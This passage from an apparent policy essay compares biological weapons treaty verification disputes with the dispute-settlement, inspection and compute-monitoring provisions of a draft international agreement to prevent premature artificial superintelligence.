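Several Council members concluded that the treaty needed its own way to check compliance. India and Brazil called for a legally binding verification protocol when explaining their votes, and Ghana said that only further assessment by "relevant institutions" could settle what Ukraine's programmes were. Norway wanted to keep the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons independent of the Council and its veto.

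The review conference that ignored Russia's claims did respond to this demand by setting up a working group, open to all states parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, including measures on "compliance and verification". The conference gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group needs consensus among the states parties, which now number 190 after two joined in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

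The main recommendation on compliance in the chair's draft report of October 2025 is to create another working group, which would spend several years developing measures. The BWC Working Group draft lists what the new group should consider, including compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and a possible new organisation to run them. One item, which addresses the problem that Russia's complaint exposed, is "investigative measures able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations" of a breach while protecting national security information and commercial secrets. Like the current group, the new one would have to adopt its report by consensus.

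States have struggled to agree even on this modest plan. The December 2025 session ended without a final report, after delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). By February 2026 nobody opposed creating the successor group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but delegates disagreed about what it should discuss. One argument was over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some states said that verification cannot work unless it is binding, while others wanted to leave room for voluntary measures alongside a binding core. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some of them wanted to include Article X, which promises peaceful scientific cooperation.

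A Dutch diplomat resolved part of this in August 2026. A United Nations transcript of the session's last day shows him presenting three short paragraphs modelled on Article I, to which nobody objected. They direct the new group to the activities that the article prohibits, to agents and toxins and their quantities, and to equipment and means of delivery. Almost all the subparagraphs on what the verification talks might cover then had provisional agreement, as did most of the rest of the report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the secretariat's figure of 93.5% of the text, which includes passages that delegates had accepted only in informal talks.

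That percentage overstates how much is settled, because the agreement is conditional. If the group fails to adopt the whole report, no state has to stand by any paragraph it accepted. The compliance section therefore depends on disputes that have little to do with compliance. The worst of these concerns export controls on biological materials and technology, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as still deeply contested after the August session. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions, and its account also shows the United States resisting several passages. Russia has also continued to raise the Ukraine dispute in these talks. It wants states to consider its proposal that the yearly confidence-building reports cover military laboratories overseas.

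The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish its work. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. If the delegates adopt the report, it goes to the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve the new group on verification. Under the October 2025 draft, that group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, ten years after Russia's complaint.

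## How a draft AI agreement would settle disputes

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so the BWC's procedures can only be compared with a proposal. The main one is the complete draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to the November 2025 text. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also includes a draft treaty, but that treaty is for building advanced AI jointly.

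The MIRI draft measures AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, must be in a declared and monitored facility. A technical body under a Director-General coordinates this work, and an Executive Council oversees it.

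### From a question to the use of force

Under Article XI of the draft agreement, any party can raise a concern about another party, even if it is unsure what it has seen. It notifies that state, the Director-General and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Like the BWC, the agreement does not define an adequate answer, so a flat denial within five days would meet the requirement.

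If the answer does not resolve the matter, the worried state can ask the Council for help. The Council can share information, hold closed technical sessions and have the technical body compile documents. But the Council has no deadline of its own, so a dispute that arises within hours could wait indefinitely for a decision.

Article X provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another state's request. The request needs "credible information", but the article does not require a state to wait five days for clarification first. Once the Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the accused can stall unless it has accepted a list of names in advance. A state does not have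 to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII defines these broadly enough to include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A single party may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to do so. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" action. The party does not need the Council's authorisation, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

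This makes a false accusation much more dangerous than it is under the BWC. Under a similar article, Russia could have cited its 2022 dossier as legal grounds for bombing Ukrainian laboratories, because the attacking state makes the first judgment of what is credible. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence anyway, and that explicit rules can at least restrain them. But the draft bases this right on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

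### What the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The commentary on Article XI cites the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, as its model. The CWC gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and Scher and colleagues cut this to five because digital developments spread quickly. They also took challenge inspections from the CWC but changed the voting rule.

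Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state party demand an inspection of any site on another's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes 31 votes, three quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the Council is divided or does not act, the inspection goes ahead. Under the draft AI agreement, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, so a single member can block it.

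The CWC's rule has never been tested in practice, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. States may have held back because the accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and because inspectors who found nothing would give the accused a public victory. The accused could also respond by requesting an inspection itself.

The United States' CWC implementation act of 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of a government making private industry comply with a treaty, also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The act would not excuse a refusal under the treaty, but it suggests how a powerful state might behave if an inspector asked to see a military data centre.

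### A council of two

Under Article III, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If the United States suspects a secret project in China, China can therefore block an inspection, the finding of a violation and any penalty that depends on that finding. If the United States then attacks the site, the United States can block a finding that the attack was disproportionate.

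The AI draft recreates the Security Council's veto but leaves out the Council's neglected rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. Adding that rule would not help when one member accuses the other, because both would have to abstain and nobody would be left to vote.

An earlier version would not have let a single country block an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a 2025 book, proposed a council of 15 that could order inspections by majority vote. Five seats would have gone to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected states. A conference of all the parties would also have considered questions of compliance. Scher and colleagues replaced this with the smaller council, arguing that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China and that a body with few members can respond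 faster.

The consensus rule matters less when a third country is accused, since it has no vote and the two members, the United States and China, can send inspectors over its objection. But when the accused is one of those two, or a state that either wants to protect, other parties have about as little power as most BWC members had in November 2022. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they cannot vote.

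To deal with deadlock, the draft would have the United States and China each check compliance for themselves. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered. At declared facilities, inspectors from both countries must be present and must approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Both governments can then know what is happening at those facilities without relying on the Council.

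This is a good answer for declared facilities but a much weaker one for a hidden site in the rival's territory, where the accuser would have to rely on satellites, intercepted communications and informants, roughly what the United States had on Sverdlovsk in 1980. The draft offers informants more than the BWC does, including asylum and protection for their families. Even so, independent verification can convince only the government that carries it out. The accused could deny everything, and other countries would again have to choose whom to believe.

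A state might hesitate to refuse an inspection because refusal would look like an admission and could lead to Protective Actions. But the prospect of Protective Actions would deter refusal only if one nuclear power would really bomb another's data centre, which is doubtful. A state that cannot get a ruling might leave the agreement instead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) regards the START nuclear treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in START's successor while alleging American non-compliance.

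### A secret training run

Suppose one government learns that a secret training run of just over 10^24 FLOP has begun in the other's territory, and complains the same day. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips rarely reach their maximum, so this estimate uses 4 × 10^14, or about 40%. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the run in just under three days, and 1,000 chips would take about 29 days. At the draft's 2025 prices, the larger cluster's chips would cost roughly $310 million and the smaller's $31 million. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need nearly five years.

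The table compares these runs with the draft's deadlines and with the dates of the 2022 BWC dispute, counted from Russia's request for a consultative meeting. It assumes each cluster starts a new run as soon as it finishes one.

| Day | Event | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earliest deadline for access under the AI draft, if the Council approves at once | 35% of the first run | 3% of the first run |
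| 5 | Clarification due under the AI draft | First run finished on day 3 | 17% of the first run |
| 58 | BWC consultative meeting opened | 20 runs finished | 2 runs finished |
| 126 | Security Council voted | 43 runs finished | 4 runs finished |

The BWC's timetable would be too slow to stop either run. The draft's five days would leave time to stop the slower one, but the faster one would be over before the accused had to explain itself. Interrupting the faster run would require the accuser to request an inspection immediately and the accused to vote in favour.

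The accuser would also have to notice a violation in time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a hidden site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That analysis does not establish the smallest site that could be found. The fast run therefore needs a building of the kind that intelligence agencies have the best chance of spotting before training starts. The slow run leaves more time for a complaint but may not prompt one.

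If inspectors arrived after the run had ended, they would find less than Meselson's team found at Sverdlovsk after 13 years. A training run makes nobody ill, its product is a file that could fit on a portable drive, and the operator can delete the logs. The search of departing vehicles might catch a drive, but not a copy already sent over a network. Even if inspectors obtained the model, they could not prove from its abilities how much computation had produced it. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so a strong model might come from a small run.

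The hardware would be harder to hide, which gives the draft an advantage. Inspectors who found 1,000 undeclared chips would not have to prove what the chips had been doing, because an undeclared cluster of that size is itself a violation. An operator that removed the chips might still leave behind heavy power and cooling equipment, electricity bills, purchase records and employees who could talk. At a declared site, monitoring would produce evidence before anyone complained. The measures listed in the earlier version include tamper-proof cameras, readings of power use and network traffic, and repeating a declared computation elsewhere to check that the operator described it truthfully.

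### How far the comparison with biology goes

AI disputes most resemble biological weapons disputes in their evidence, since lawful and unlawful work can look the same in both fields. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes had a physical test to tell the two apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. The speed of connections between chips is a partial substitute that can help distinguish training from ordinary use, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections. New methods could remove that difference.

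Both kinds of inspection could also expose secrets. Biological inspectors might see commercial strains or defensive research, while AI inspectors might see training code, private data or a military computer centre. The draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, which would make the agreement easier to accept but also let a cheating state know where to hide violations. The political problem is similar too. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have vetoes in the Security Council, so a complaint modelled on the BWC's Article VI would be weakest against them.

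A current dispute over distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, resembles a failed consultation. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), reports that American officials complained about the practice at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, and in September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies. The two sides disagree about whether distillation is wrong, so better evidence of who copied what would not settle the dispute.

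A limit on computation would not settle it either. Reuters describes one project that used 10,750 examples, built from an OpenAI model's answers, to train a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Even if every example ran to 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, half a percent of the draft's threshold for monitoring. The complainant would have to rely on the draft's separate restrictions on research, whose boundaries are much more open to argument.

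Where the limit does apply, the draft avoids the question of purpose, which is the hardest one under the BWC. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser needs to establish only the amount of computation. Chips also suit this approach better than germs because they do not reproduce, few companies can make them, and the draft requires each state to register its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days.

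Estimating computation from a distance is less reliable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The same mistake would matter little if a training run were 50 times over the limit, but near the limit it could lead to an accusation against a state that had complied. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such low figures are bad news for any agreement that depends on monitoring computing power. The worry is reasonable, because if strong models need fewer chips, a hidden site can be smaller.

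Private companies also play a larger part in AI disputes than they did in the BWC disputes. Russia's charges mentioned contractors but concerned what the Pentagon had paid for. A government accused over a training run might not know what a company had done in a rented data centre, so it could answer honestly within five days and still be wrong. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal and commercial obstacles may stop verification before technical ones do. Responsibility could also cross borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and their ban on assisting prohibited research covers all three states.

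Companies can also let outsiders in without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators could help a government answer a complaint quickly, though a rival government might not trust people the company had invited. The evaluators also could not help with a complaint about a site the company had hidden from them.
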